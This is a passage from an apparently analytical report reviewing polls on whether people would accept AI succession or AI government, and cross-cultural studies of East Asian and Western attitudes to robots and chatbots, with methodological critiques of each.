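The 80% is weak evidence of opposition to machine successors, because the choice had little to do with them. The first statement also endorsed protecting children, privacy rights and holding companies accountable. The alternative called for fast progress, light regulation and letting markets decide, and didn't propose replacing anyone. A parent worried about chatbots would choose the first statement without thinking about the survival of the species, and a libertarian who cared about humanity might choose the second. Given a more focused pair of statements, 77% preferred AI to stay under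 human control and 11% preferred it to run more independently.

Voters also rated single principles, which are easier to interpret.

| Principle | Agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI must not severely limit humanity's future options or irreversibly reduce our agency | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| AI must not get legal personhood or be designed to deserve it | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Companies must not use AI to exploit children through emotional attachment | 77% | 13% | 10% |

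The first principle rules out both AI rule and extinction, but the 7% who disagree with it don't necessarily want a machine successor. In the third row, 10% gave an answer that would mean they want companies to exploit children. Most of them probably misread the item or weren't paying attention, even though the pollster's weighting took attention checks into account. Similar mistakes could account for all of the 7%. The poll is therefore compatible with almost no American voters wanting a machine successor, and it can't measure a group that small or show which party or religion its members belong to.

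Another poll, by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found similar majority views. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The support for an off switch suggests that most of these voters are not ready to accept a machine successor, at least not yet.

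### Blurring what is human

Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025 (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Of these, 64.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not", and 59.4% agreed that it will cross boundaries that should never be crossed.

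These are forecasts that include a judgement, since "too difficult" implies that the blurring is bad. Some respondents may have been thinking of mergers between people and machines, but many were probably thinking of faked videos and chatbots that pass for people. Some of those who expected the blurring also saw benefits in AI. In the same survey, 65.9% agreed that AI will let humanity push beyond its current limits, so at least 30% must have agreed with both statements.

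Despite discomfort about boundaries, only 26.5% of respondents agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. Democrats and Republicans saw almost the same level of risk to society from AI, but Eom and colleagues don't give party figures for the statements about what is human.

Enthusiasm for AI is no better a sign of successionism. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters an unattributed quotation from the investor Marc Andreessen, who has praised effective accelerationists. It calls AI perhaps the best thing our civilisation has created and its development "a moral obligation". 32% of voters agreed and 31% disagreed. But Andreessen says the obligation is to ourselves and our children, so those who agreed had good reason to think that humans would be there to benefit.

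### Young voters and AI government

A poll by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and the polling company Rasmussen Reports appears to show far more willingness to hand over power. They questioned 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39. According to The Christian Post's *Survey*, 41% supported giving an advanced AI authority to control public policymaking, including 55% of conservatives and 54% of people aged 25 to 29. Support was 36% for giving AI control over individual and family rights, including speech and religious practice, and 35% for letting it command the world's largest militaries.

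An AI with command of the armies and the power to define people's rights would come close to ruling them, so this is the nearest thing to evidence that many people accept one kind of machine successor. But the questions included reasons to agree that were based on human welfare. The military proposal had "the express purpose of reducing the number of people who die from war", and someone who agrees to that wants to save human lives. Respondents might also have assumed that a government could revoke the AI's authority later.

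Heartland regards the results as alarming. In 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*, Donald Kendal, who directs the centre that ran the poll, called the trend "incredibly dangerous". He said that young people think institutions are already too broken for AI to make them worse, but the press reports don't show whether the poll tested this explanation. Because Heartland opposes AI government, it has a reason to make support for the idea look high.

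The conservative figure is the most striking, because conservatives are usually wary of concentrated power. If they made up a third of the sample, support among everyone else would be about 34%. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from careless answering, which is a particular problem among young people on opt-in panels. If "conservative" and "support" were both near the top of their lists, people who clicked the first option each time would be recorded as conservatives who support AI control of policy. Beliefnet reports that 49% "strongly opposed" such control. If that is right, only 10% opposed it mildly or had no opinion, which is surprisingly few for an idea that most people have never considered.

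Broader samples that include older people give a different impression. Respondents in a Pew survey of about 5,000 Americans generally did not want AI to make decisions about how to govern the country, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025). Heartland's poll included nobody over 39, so it can't establish that young people differ from older people. In Britain, Waite and Spencer found that adults under 40 were more likely than older people to think robots will one day have souls, but few people of any age thought so, and holding that belief doesn't mean someone would accept a machine successor.

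### A survey that offered replacement as a choice

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked visitors to the Future of Life Institute's website who should be in control if superintelligence arrives and which of twelve futures they preferred. Because the respondents were visitors to the site, the results can't represent the public. The futures came from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, called "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and people come to see the AIs as worthy heirs. In others, AIs wipe humans out against their will, rule them kindly, or never arrive because humanity destroys itself first.

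That list separates outcomes that most pollsters combine, and it includes extinction both with and without a machine successor. But the 14,866 respondents chose to take part, and many had presumably come because of a book about superintelligence, so they were likely to be far more comfortable with the subject than most people. A person's favourite outcome is also a poor measure of which others they would tolerate. Someone who picks a utopia shared by humans and machines may consider "Descendants" a close second or the worst catastrophe imaginable.

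## Attitudes toward robots in East Asia and the West

Research may not support strict divisions between cultures in their attitudes toward robots, according to the Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age*. People often claim that East Asians, above all the Japanese, like robots and that Westerners fear them. The article quotes a version of this claim by the author Thomas Ramge, who wrote that Europeans see robots as enemies, Americans as servants, the Chinese as colleagues and the Japanese as friends.

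The claim combines five statements, and some could be true while others are false:

1. Most East Asians like robots and most Westerners fear them.
2. East Asians say more favourable things about robots than Westerners do, even if both groups like robots or both dislike them.
3. East Asians also have more favourable automatic associations with robots.
4. East Asians are less disturbed than Westerners by machines that look, talk or feel like people.
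5. People in China, Japan and South Korea have similar attitudes.

### Two ways to measure an attitude

Psychologists distinguish explicit attitudes, which people state, from implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from how quickly people respond in a sorting task.

The usual measure of explicit attitudes is the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), which researchers in Japan developed from people's own descriptions of their anxieties about robots. Respondents rate 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six are about dealing with robots, such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot". Five are about robots' influence on society, including whether they would be bad for children. The last three are mostly about robots with emotions, and researchers reverse their scores because agreement with them is favourable. Totals run from 14 to 70, with higher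 totals more negative, and someone who is undecided about every statement scores 42.

Agreement with the other eleven statements counts as negative, so people who habitually agree with survey statements look more hostile than they are. Someone who answered "agree" to all 14 would score 50. The scale may also suit Japan better than other countries. In *The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and Reactions to Robot Behaviour*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues gave an English version to 28 people at a British university and dropped three statements that didn't fit with the rest. They suspect that such quirks in the scale, rather than real differences in attitude, explain some of the gaps other researchers have found between countries.

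The Implicit Association Test measures how strongly a person links two ideas. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, had participants sort pictures and words as fast as they could by pressing one of two keys:

1. They sort pictures into robots and humans.
2. They sort words into good and bad.
3. They sort both, using one key for robots and bad words and the other for humans and good words.
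4. They sort the pictures again with the keys swapped.
5. They sort both again, now using one key for robots and good words and the other for humans and bad words.

A person who links robots with bad things should be faster in step 3 than in step 5. Researchers divide the difference in average response time by the standard deviation of the person's response times to get a D-score. If someone averages 100 milliseconds longer in step 5 and the standard deviation is 300 milliseconds, the score is about 0.33. Zero means no preference, and a positive score means a preference for humans. Diana and colleagues treat 0.15 as a slight preference, 0.35 as moderate and 0.65 as strong.

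The test compares robots with humans, so a person who likes both but likes humans more gets a positive score. A person's associations can also differ from their beliefs. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) cites research in which heavy drinkers had negative associations with alcohol on the standard test but positive ones on a version designed to capture personal preferences. The standard test may have picked up society's disapproval of drinking, and a test about robots could likewise pick up associations that come from film plots.

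### What people say and how fast they sort

Diana and colleagues recruited 669 Japanese and Dutch people for two experiments, but only 320 completed both measures. Of the 270 they excluded for incomplete data, 210 were Japanese, so the Japanese participants who remained may be unusual.

In the first experiment, with participants aged 17 to 30, the Dutch averaged 43.6 on the NARS and the Japanese 38.0. After adjustment for age and education, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051). The second experiment, with older participants, gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = .086). Its published totals are almost equal, at 36.1 for the Dutch and 36.3 for the Japanese, but the results for the three groups of statements imply a Dutch total about two points higher. The Dutch were more negative about robots with emotions only in the first experiment, and about dealing with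 robots only in the second.

On the sorting task, both nationalities slightly favoured humans. The Dutch favoured them more in the first experiment (0.33 versus 0.19 on the robot version), and the Japanese did in the second (0.29 versus 0.25). The national difference was not significant in either experiment when results from the robot version were combined with those from a version that used computer avatars. The researchers conclude that culture affects explicit but not implicit attitudes, though their evidence for the explicit difference is weak.

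Dutch participants who said more negative things about robots tended to favour humans more in the sorting task, but among Japanese participants the two measures were unrelated.

MacDorman and colleagues also found small differences between academics at Indiana University in the United States and Osaka University in Japan. Nearly all the Japanese participants were men, so it is fairest to compare only the men. The Japanese men had much more experience of robots, such as attending exhibitions or building them. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), the Japanese men averaged −1.76 and the American men −2.23. On a warmth scale from −5 to +5, the Japanese men gave robots 0.94 and the American men gave them 0.42. Both groups gave people about 1.2.

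These figures count against the first of the five statements. The Japanese academics clearly preferred people to robots, and the Americans felt slightly warm towards robots. Both groups rated people as more threatening than robots.

When MacDorman and colleagues used pleasant and unpleasant words in the sorting task, the Japanese and American men had the same average score, in favour of humans. In a second version, with pictures of weapons and harmless objects, both groups linked weapons with robots more than with people, and the link was slightly stronger among the Americans (0.23 versus 0.15). These results give the third statement some support on danger but none on pleasantness, at least among professors.

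### Robots that look or feel like people

Studies of humanlike machines offer better support for the claim. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) reports three experiments in which Americans and Japanese rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel with a particular robot. The researchers reversed these ratings to get a comfort score from 0 to 10. The second experiment, with 393 people, included Nadine, a robot that a roboticist had built to look like herself. Some saw Nadine, some saw a simpler home robot called Kuri, and the rest saw a photograph of the roboticist. The researchers told half of those who saw the photograph that it showed a human and the other half that it showed a robot.

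| What participants saw | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| The roboticist, described as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The roboticist, described as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Calling the woman in the photograph a robot lowered Americans' comfort by 3.7 points and Japanese people's by 1.7. She looked the same whether or not she was called a robot, so the drop must come from what people think about a machine that passes for a human.

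The pattern could also come from how participants use rating scales. If Japanese participants tend to avoid the ends of a scale, their average ratings will be closer together whatever they see. Consistent with this, they rated the human lower than the Americans did and the humanlike robots higher. In the first experiment, the Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with two simple robots. The Japanese were more comfortable with Nadine, but that difference could have been due to chance.

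The third experiment is harder to explain by a cautious use of the scale, which can shrink a difference but can't reverse it. Participants read about Pepper, a customer service robot, and some of them also read that it could understand and express emotions. This lowered Americans' comfort from 6.78 to 5.86 but raised Japanese comfort from 5.02 to 5.64. However, the Japanese increase was only just significant after controls for age and gender, and the Americans had the higher average with either description.

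An earlier experiment got the opposite result. Bartneck (2008), in *Who like androids more*, showed 112 people in Japan and the United States pictures of faces and told them that all were robots. The pictures included toy and humanoid robots, androids with lifelike skin, and computer graphics or photographs of real women. The Japanese participants liked the obviously mechanical robots more than the Americans did and liked the lifelike faces less.

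Castelo and Sarvary measured unease about meeting a robot at home or at work, whereas Bartneck asked whether a face seemed nice, friendly, kind and pleasant. People can find a robot's face pleasant and still feel uneasy about having that robot at home. The papers are also fourteen years apart, and Bartneck expected that repeating his study ten years later would produce different results. The fourth statement may therefore be true of unease but not of liking, or it may have become true since 2008.

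### Bonding with chatbots

Psychologists found clearer support for the claim by asking about chatbots instead of robots. In their first study, 419 students of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent at a Canadian university rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Both groups rated the chatbot lowest, but the gap between stranger and chatbot was about a quarter of a standard deviation among students of East Asian descent and a full standard deviation among those of European descent.

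The students then read a text conversation after which one person reported feeling emotionally connected to the other party. Everyone read the same words, but some were told that the other party was a human and others that it was a chatbot. The chatbot version unnerved students more than the human version did, by one standard deviation among Europeans and 0.6 among East Asians. European students also disapproved of the bond with the chatbot more than East Asian students did, but that difference was no longer significant when the analysis included students who had misidentified the other party.

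The second study compared 360 adults in the United States with 314 in China and 310 in Japan. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than to a stranger, and Americans expected the reverse. Japanese participants also rated the chatbot more favourably, relative to humans, than Americans did. But when they judged someone else's bond with a chatbot, Japanese participants rated it lower than a human bond by about as much as Americans did. Overall, they were also more unnerved than Americans by the conversations they read.

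Nobody in either study talked to a chatbot, so the results show what people expect to enjoy. The difference could disappear in a real conversation.

### Japan compared with other Western countries

Surveys comparing Japan with Britain have produced conflicting results. For *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn surveyed 100 people in each country in early 2014, half in their twenties and half in their fifties. British respondents agreed more with negative statements about humanoid robots, such as that they would take jobs or make people lazier. But for *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues asked 335 people, mostly students, to describe in their own words how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread, and 71% of the Japanese mentioned something negative, compared with 49% of the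 British.

The two results are compatible if British people think of few objections to robots unprompted but readily agree with those a researcher suggests. The second survey also asked what robots should not do. Of those who answered, 71% of the British and 41% of the Japanese named tasks that call for human qualities, such as caring or making decisions. The Japanese more often ruled out things like crime and war, which are wrong for humans too.

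Comparisons with other Western countries don't consistently show that Japanese people view robots more favourably. Kanya (2024), in *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, found that Japanese participants felt more discomfort with a small robot called Sota than Austrians did. Castelo and Sarvary describe an experiment in which Australians found a very humanlike android more likeable than Japanese participants did. MacDorman and colleagues report that Swedes focused on the animal-like qualities of Paro, a robot seal for therapy, while the Japanese focused on how it looked and felt, but this doesn't show who liked it more. Haring cites a finding that Japanese and British people answered a questionnaire about Paro in the same way, and that their opinions of it improved after they had handled it.

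The study with the widest range of countries is *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007). The researchers gave the NARS to 467 people in seven countries and recruited about half of them from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The table gives the average answer for each group of statements, where 3 is neutral and 5 is the most negative.

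| Country | Dealing with robots | Influence on society | Emotions | Recruited from Aibo communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 | 63% |
| United Kingdom | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 50% |
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 | 60% |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 32% |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 | 38% |
| China | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 | 55% |
| Mexico | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 | 24% |

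Average attitudes in the United States and the Western European countries were all neutral or better, so these samples don't show Westerners fearing robots. Japan did not differ significantly from the United States, Britain or the Netherlands on any of the three measures. Japan's average on the measure of robots' effect on society was better than neutral and less negative than the averages of four of the other six countries, although Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the Japanese are concerned about this effect.

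Aibo fans were more positive about robots than other participants, which makes countries where the researchers found many fans look more positive. This could explain part of the gap between the United States and Germany. Among the 144 people who had played with an Aibo, owning one made no significant difference, but those who played with it more often were more positive about robots with emotions. The Mexican sample had only 21 people.

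### How large the differences are

The last column of the next table gives the approximate share of the variation in answers that is associated with the difference described, after setting aside the effects of other factors in the analysis. The figures are only roughly comparable because most are converted from published test statistics and the studies' designs differ.

| Study | Participants | Difference | Share of variation |
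|---|---|---|---|
| Diana and colleagues | 164 and 156 Japanese and Dutch people | The Dutch were more negative on the NARS | 2% in each experiment; may be chance |
| MacDorman and colleagues | About 460 male academics in Japan and the US | Americans preferred people to robots more strongly | 3% |
| Castelo and Sarvary | 393, 393 and 403 Japanese and Americans | Humanlike looks or emotions affected Americans' comfort less favourably | 2%, 4% and 3% |
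| Bartneck | 112 Japanese and Americans | Lifelike faces appealed less to the Japanese | 19% |
| Chatbot studies | 675 students in Canada; 984 adults in the US, China and Japan | East Asians rated chatbots higher relative to people | 6% in Canada; 16% for China and the US; 11% for Japan and the US |
| Nomura and colleagues | 200 Japanese and British people | The British agreed more with negative statements | 11% |
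| Syrdal and colleagues | 335 Japanese and British people | The Japanese volunteered more negative remarks | 8% |
| Bartneck and colleagues | 467 people in seven countries | Countries differed on dealing with robots | 14% |

In a simple comparison of two countries, if country explains 2% of the variation in attitudes, a random person from the more negative country would be more negative than a random person from the other about 58% of the time. At 11%, the larger British figure, this rises to about 69%, so many Japanese people would still be more negative about robots than many Britons.

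The larger differences also conflict, with Nomura's survey and the chatbot studies supporting the claim and Syrdal's survey and Bartneck's picture study contradicting it. A strong general liking for robots in Japan should have shown up however researchers asked. People's answers seem to depend more on the kind of machine and the form of the question than on whether they live in East Asia or the West.

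### China, Japan and South Korea

Most of these studies use Japan to represent East Asia, but Chinese and Japanese attitudes differ. Among Bartneck and colleagues' participants, the Chinese were significantly more negative than the Japanese about dealing with robots, even though the two samples had similar shares of Aibo fans. The Chinese participants were close to the Germans and the Dutch on that measure.

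Japan looks friendlier to robots than China in one study but less friendly to chatbots in another. Chinese participants compared chatbots with human partners more favourably than Japanese participants did, though the difference accounted for only about 1% of the variation, far less than the gap between either country and the United States. Unlike Japanese participants, Chinese participants also approved of someone else's bond with a chatbot about as much as a bond with a human.

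There is less evidence about South Korea. Castelo and Sarvary describe a survey in which Japanese people were more likely than Koreans or Americans to assume that robots have human characteristics, such as autonomy and emotions. Diana and colleagues cite research in which Japanese people were also more positive about robots than Koreans were. If Koreans can be closer to Americans than to the Japanese on such questions, researchers can't treat a Japanese sample as representative of East Asia. Nomura and colleagues also mention a difference between Japanese and Taiwanese preferences for household robots.

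### From robot companions to robot heirs

Someone who believes the common claim might conclude that East Asians would also be readier to leave the world to machines. The reasoning would be:

1. East Asians are more comfortable than Westerners with robots as helpers and companions.
2. People who are more comfortable with robots in these roles are more willing to accept a machine successor.
3. So East Asians are more willing to accept a machine successor.

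The evidence for premise 1 is mixed, but premise 2 is the greater problem. A robot helper or companion is useful to a living person. A widow who loves her companion robot may want every lonely person to have one, but that gives her no reason to want a world without people. The Japanese academics MacDorman studied felt warmly towards robots but still preferred people.

The best argument for premise 2 is that people who are comfortable with robots have one less reason to reject machine successors. Some people may reject them because they find it disturbing for a machine to take a human's place at all. Castelo and Sarvary's photograph experiment suggests that this reaction is weaker in Japan, and Japanese respondents to Syrdal's open-ended survey were less likely to say that tasks needing human qualities should be reserved for people. But people who don't find the idea disturbing can still have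 other objections, such as the deaths involved or the loss of human families and traditions.

Other results suggest that the obstacle to accepting machine successors is no smaller in Japan. Nomura and colleagues measured deeper objections to robots, such as the belief that developing humanoid robots is blasphemous, and found no significant difference between Japan and Britain. In Hiromitsu's seven-country survey, Japanese participants favoured the duty not to end humanity more, relative to their other answers, than participants in any other country. That duty isn't specifically about machines, but people who hold it strongly seem unlikely to welcome a successor that required everyone to die.

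The NARS is particularly unsuitable for predicting whether people would accept a machine successor. It counts agreement with the statement "I feel that in the future society will be dominated by robots" as a negative attitude. On this item, someone who looks forward to robots taking over would therefore score as more hostile to robots than someone who thinks it impossible.

Nomura and colleagues warn that a change in attitude toward one type of robot may not carry over to other types. To find out whether people who are comfortable with robot companions are also more accepting of machine successors, researchers would have to ask the same people about both, in several East Asian and Western countries. The questions about successors would need to distinguish machines replacing humans after extinction from humans living under AI rule.

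Even a strong link within each country between comfort with robots and acceptance of machine successors would not show that East Asians are more accepting than Westerners. The people most comfortable with robots might be the most accepting in both Japan and the United States, while the Japanese as a whole were less accepting than Americans, for example because they felt a stronger duty to continue their family line. Researchers would have to compare acceptance between the countries directly. To test whether comfort affects acceptance, they could give some people a companion robot for several weeks and measure whether their views on machine successors change along with their feelings about the robot.

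## Explanations of the East Asian and Western difference

There is evidence that East Asians often don't like machines more than Westerners do, so any explanation of why they sometimes do has to account for both results. A cause that should make East Asians fond of machines in general would predict a difference even where none has been found.

In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) propose three frameworks: history, religion and exposure. Exposure covers stories about machines and contact with real ones. They acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they describe are untested.

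### Animism and human exceptionalism

Early societies in both East and West may have believed that spirits animated the natural world. Yam and colleagues argue that Shinto and Buddhism kept much of this animism, while Western religion and philosophy came to treat humans as exceptional. Set out in steps, the argument from animism to friendly robots is:

1. Shinto teaches that divine spirits, or kami, live in natural things such as mountains, seas and flowers, and Buddhism does not reserve spiritual worth for humans.
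2. People who grow up among these traditions readily see spirit or inner life in things that aren't human.
3. They see it in manufactured things too, including robots.
4. People are friendlier towards things in which they see an inner life.
5. So people who grow up among these traditions are friendlier towards robots.

People can keep a way of thinking after they lose the beliefs behind it, so history matters as well as religion. Someone in Tokyo who doesn't believe in kami might still greet the house on coming home. Yam and colleagues compare this persistence with a finding from China, where people from regions that traditionally grew rice still think differently from people in wheat-growing regions.

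In the West, according to this explanation, people who draw a sharp line between humans and everything else see machines as an out-group, and people tend to treat out-groups worse. An intelligent machine may also threaten their sense of being special, not only their jobs.

If animism explains the difference, East Asians should be clearly more animistic than Westerners. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) compared 153 people from South Korea and Japan with 160 from Germany and the United States. Participants said how far they could accept ideas such as a spirit living in the sea. The East Asians were more animistic, but region accounted for only about 1% of the variation in animism.

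Participants then saw 13 scenes of a humanoid robot, iCub, in everyday situations. They rated how well each scene fitted a mechanical description, such as "iCub is scanning the environment", and a mental one, such as "iCub is interested in these objects". They also placed the robot on a line between a picture of a robot and a picture of a human. Westerners who were more animistic placed iCub closer to the human. East Asians who were more animistic did not, but they were more inclined to explain its actions by thoughts and intentions.

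These results give some support to step 3 in both regions, but not to step 4, because Spatola and colleagues didn't measure whether participants liked the robot. The closest evidence on step 4 comes from Ikari and colleagues, who found that animism was associated with more moral concern for robots in Japan but slightly less in the United States.

The chatbot studies in the previous section also give the argument mixed support. Chinese and Japanese adults were more animistic than Americans and more inclined to see humanlike qualities in technology, which partly accounted for their warmer expectations of chatbots. But in Canada, students of East Asian descent expected to enjoy chatbots more than students of European descent did, even though they were no more animistic. The students of East Asian descent who were born outside Canada expected to enjoy them most, so upbringing probably matters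 in some way that the animism questions did not measure.

Dreksler and colleagues cite studies in which people from countries such as China and Japan were more likely than Westerners to attribute minds to machines. Evidence from real conversations is less favourable to the religious explanation. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with an AI for about four minutes on everyday topics, then rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If monotheism stopped people from seeing themselves in machines, Egyptians and Brazilians should not have found the chatbot more humanlike than the Japanese did.

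A defender of the argument can reply that seeing spirit in a thing is different from thinking it resembles a human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Participants mostly mentioned features such as the flow of conversation and the speed of replies, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned a soul. This reply defends the claim about belief in spirits, but not the claim about friendliness toward machines. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some chatbots a human name, an informal tone and varying response times. Without added warmth, these features made Japanese participants trust the chatbot less and see it less as a friend. Each version had only about 100 Japanese participants, and the researchers describe the country results as exploratory.

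### Techno-animism and its critics

Many writers in Japan treat techno-animism as a national trait. The anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave an early version of this theory in a 1973 lecture. He said that gods had begun to live in machines, and pointed to the New Year decorations people put on their cars and the rice cakes they offered to their televisions. Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), divides the theory into three claims: that Japanese people have an unusually animistic and friendly attitude to artefacts, that this attitude comes from their traditional view of nature, and that it suits a future in which humans and machines live together.

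Kureha accepts part of the first claim. In surveys, Japanese people agreed more often than British and Irish students that inanimate things can have life or spirit, and more often than American students that a soul can dwell in an object. But people can treat a thing as alive without treating it kindly, as when someone hits a faulty television in anger. In one study, children who bullied a robot saw it as humanlike, and in Japanese folklore, tools that acquire souls after long use may put curses on people. These examples count against step 4 of the argument from animism.

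Historians have challenged the claim that Japanese people traditionally lived in harmony with nature. According to Conrad Totman, whose history of Japan's forests Kureha cites, the country had two periods of severe deforestation before it industrialised. The shogunate and villages then saved the forests for practical reasons, not out of love for them. The religious scholar Ikuo Nakamura similarly traces Japanese memorial rites for whales to fear of the animals' spirits.

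Japan may have created its special friendliness towards robots rather than inherited it. Kureha cites anthropological research by Wagner and Kovacic, who found that the Japanese government, industry and universities encouraged the development of social robots and advertised the country's supposedly unique robot culture to increase demand. Japanese engineers also borrowed animist imagery for their work.

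An invented tradition can still influence attitudes. People who hear for decades that their nation loves robots may come to love them, or at least learn to say that they do. Kureha suggests that such pressure might explain why the Japanese academics in MacDorman's study spoke more warmly of robots than the Americans did but did not associate them more closely with pleasant words. Kureha recognises that a single study of academics is weak evidence for this.

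### Astro Boy and the Terminator

Yam and colleagues argue that people absorb expectations about robots from fiction, and that frightening stories have a stronger effect because people respond more strongly to bad things than to good ones. In Japanese comics and animation, the boy robot Astro Boy fights evil and saves lives, and the robot cat Doraemon lives with a family and gets their son out of trouble. In the American film *The Terminator* (1984), a machine made to look human comes to kill. Yam and colleagues also cite research showing that Chinese and Japanese newspapers wrote about social robots less negatively than American ones did.

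These comparisons show that the stories and articles differ, but they do not show that those differences changed anyone's attitudes. Yam and colleagues cite no experiment showing that watching friendly or murderous fictional robots changes how people feel about real ones. Existing attitudes could also shape the stories and articles, since studios and editors have reason to supply what their audiences already like. The contrast depends on the choice of examples, too, because Americans grew up with R2-D2 and WALL-E as well as the Terminator.

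If stories strongly influenced attitudes, people who encountered more of them should feel warmer towards robots. Yam and colleagues describe a study by Haring and colleagues in which Japanese participants had seen more robots in the media than Europeans had, but the two groups held similar attitudes towards robots and feared them about equally.

### Contact, ageing and jobs

People often come to like what is familiar, and meeting a robot may reduce anxiety about it. If so, people who have had more contact with robots should view them more favorably, both within a country and between countries. Within Japan, students who had seen real robots were less negative about them than students who had not. Yam and colleagues also cite a study in which Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean people did, possibly because they were rarer in Germany.

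But people who like robots probably seek them out, so these correlations don't show that contact makes people like robots. The comparisons between countries are also inconsistent. Haring's European participants had more personal contact with robots than the Japanese participants did. In the chatbot study of adults, Japanese participants reported no more exposure to advanced technology than Americans, so such exposure can't explain why the Japanese expected to enjoy chatbots more.

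Contact with robots can also make people more hostile to them. Robots break down and disappoint, and Yam and colleagues report that people who worked with robots, or only read about businesses using them, felt less secure in their jobs. The number of robots in a country is a poor guide to the quality of these encounters. South Korea, Singapore and Japan have the most industrial robots relative to their size, but most people never go near a factory robot.

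Japan has an ageing population and too few workers, which gives its government a more specific reason to promote social robots. People who expect to need care may welcome a machine that can provide it. But Germany and Italy are also ageing, so need alone can't explain a difference between East and West. Countries can instead recruit care workers from abroad, and Kureha reports that the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson connects Japan's preference for robots with its reluctance to accept immigrants. Confucian ideas may even make robot carers less welcome, since Yam and colleagues expect some East Asians to feel that adult children should look after their parents themselves.

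Job security is another explanation that doesn't depend on religion. Japanese factory workers may have accepted industrial robots in the 1980s because large firms offered employment for life. Kureha raises this as a rival to techno-animism and warns that people could react differently now that such jobs are less secure. Job security can't explain attitudes to companion robots, which don't threaten factory jobs.

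### What Chinese and American people want from AI

Some psychologists try to explain the difference by how people think about themselves. People with an independent view of the self see their surroundings as a background for their own actions, while people with an interdependent view see themselves as part of their surroundings, which also act on them. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) predicted that people with an independent view would want to control AI and those with an interdependent view would want to feel connected to it.

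In a pilot survey, participants chose from seven pictures of a person and the environment, with arrows of different sizes between them. Chinese participants were more likely than European or African Americans to want the environment to influence the person. In the main survey, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people imagined an AI for a purpose such as running a home, teaching or protecting wildlife. They rated the importance of control and connection from 1 to 5, then chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages.

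| Answer | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of people controlling the AI | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to it | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| It should have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| It should have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| It should need care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| It should interact with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

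The differences are large, especially for feelings and autonomy, and they remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. Chinese participants still thought human control was important, though. The even split on whose terms an AI should set is also less alarming than it sounds, since someone imagining a tutor may only want it to decide what to teach next.

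Ge and colleagues measured views of the self and preferences about AI in separate groups of people, so they could show that both differ between China and the United States, but not that Chinese people with a more interdependent view of the self want more connection with AI. Any other difference between the countries could be the cause. The African American results also suggest that religion doesn't fully explain the preferences. Black Americans are on average at least as devoutly Christian as white Americans, but they wanted more connection with AI.

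Applying this explanation to the rest of East Asia is risky. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that the advice AI models give Japanese users reflects a traditional, group-oriented Japan, while the World Values Survey shows a modernising and secularising society. A theory that treats the Japanese as naturally interdependent could be wrong in the same way.

### Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist accounts

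Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre, offers a philosophical explanation of why there seems to be less panic about AI in China. Song argues in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that none of China's three main traditions treats humans as supreme in the universe. Confucians and Daoists place them between heaven and earth, as part of nature, and Buddhists count them as one kind of sentient being among many. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a superhuman AI could be just another powerful being to live alongside.

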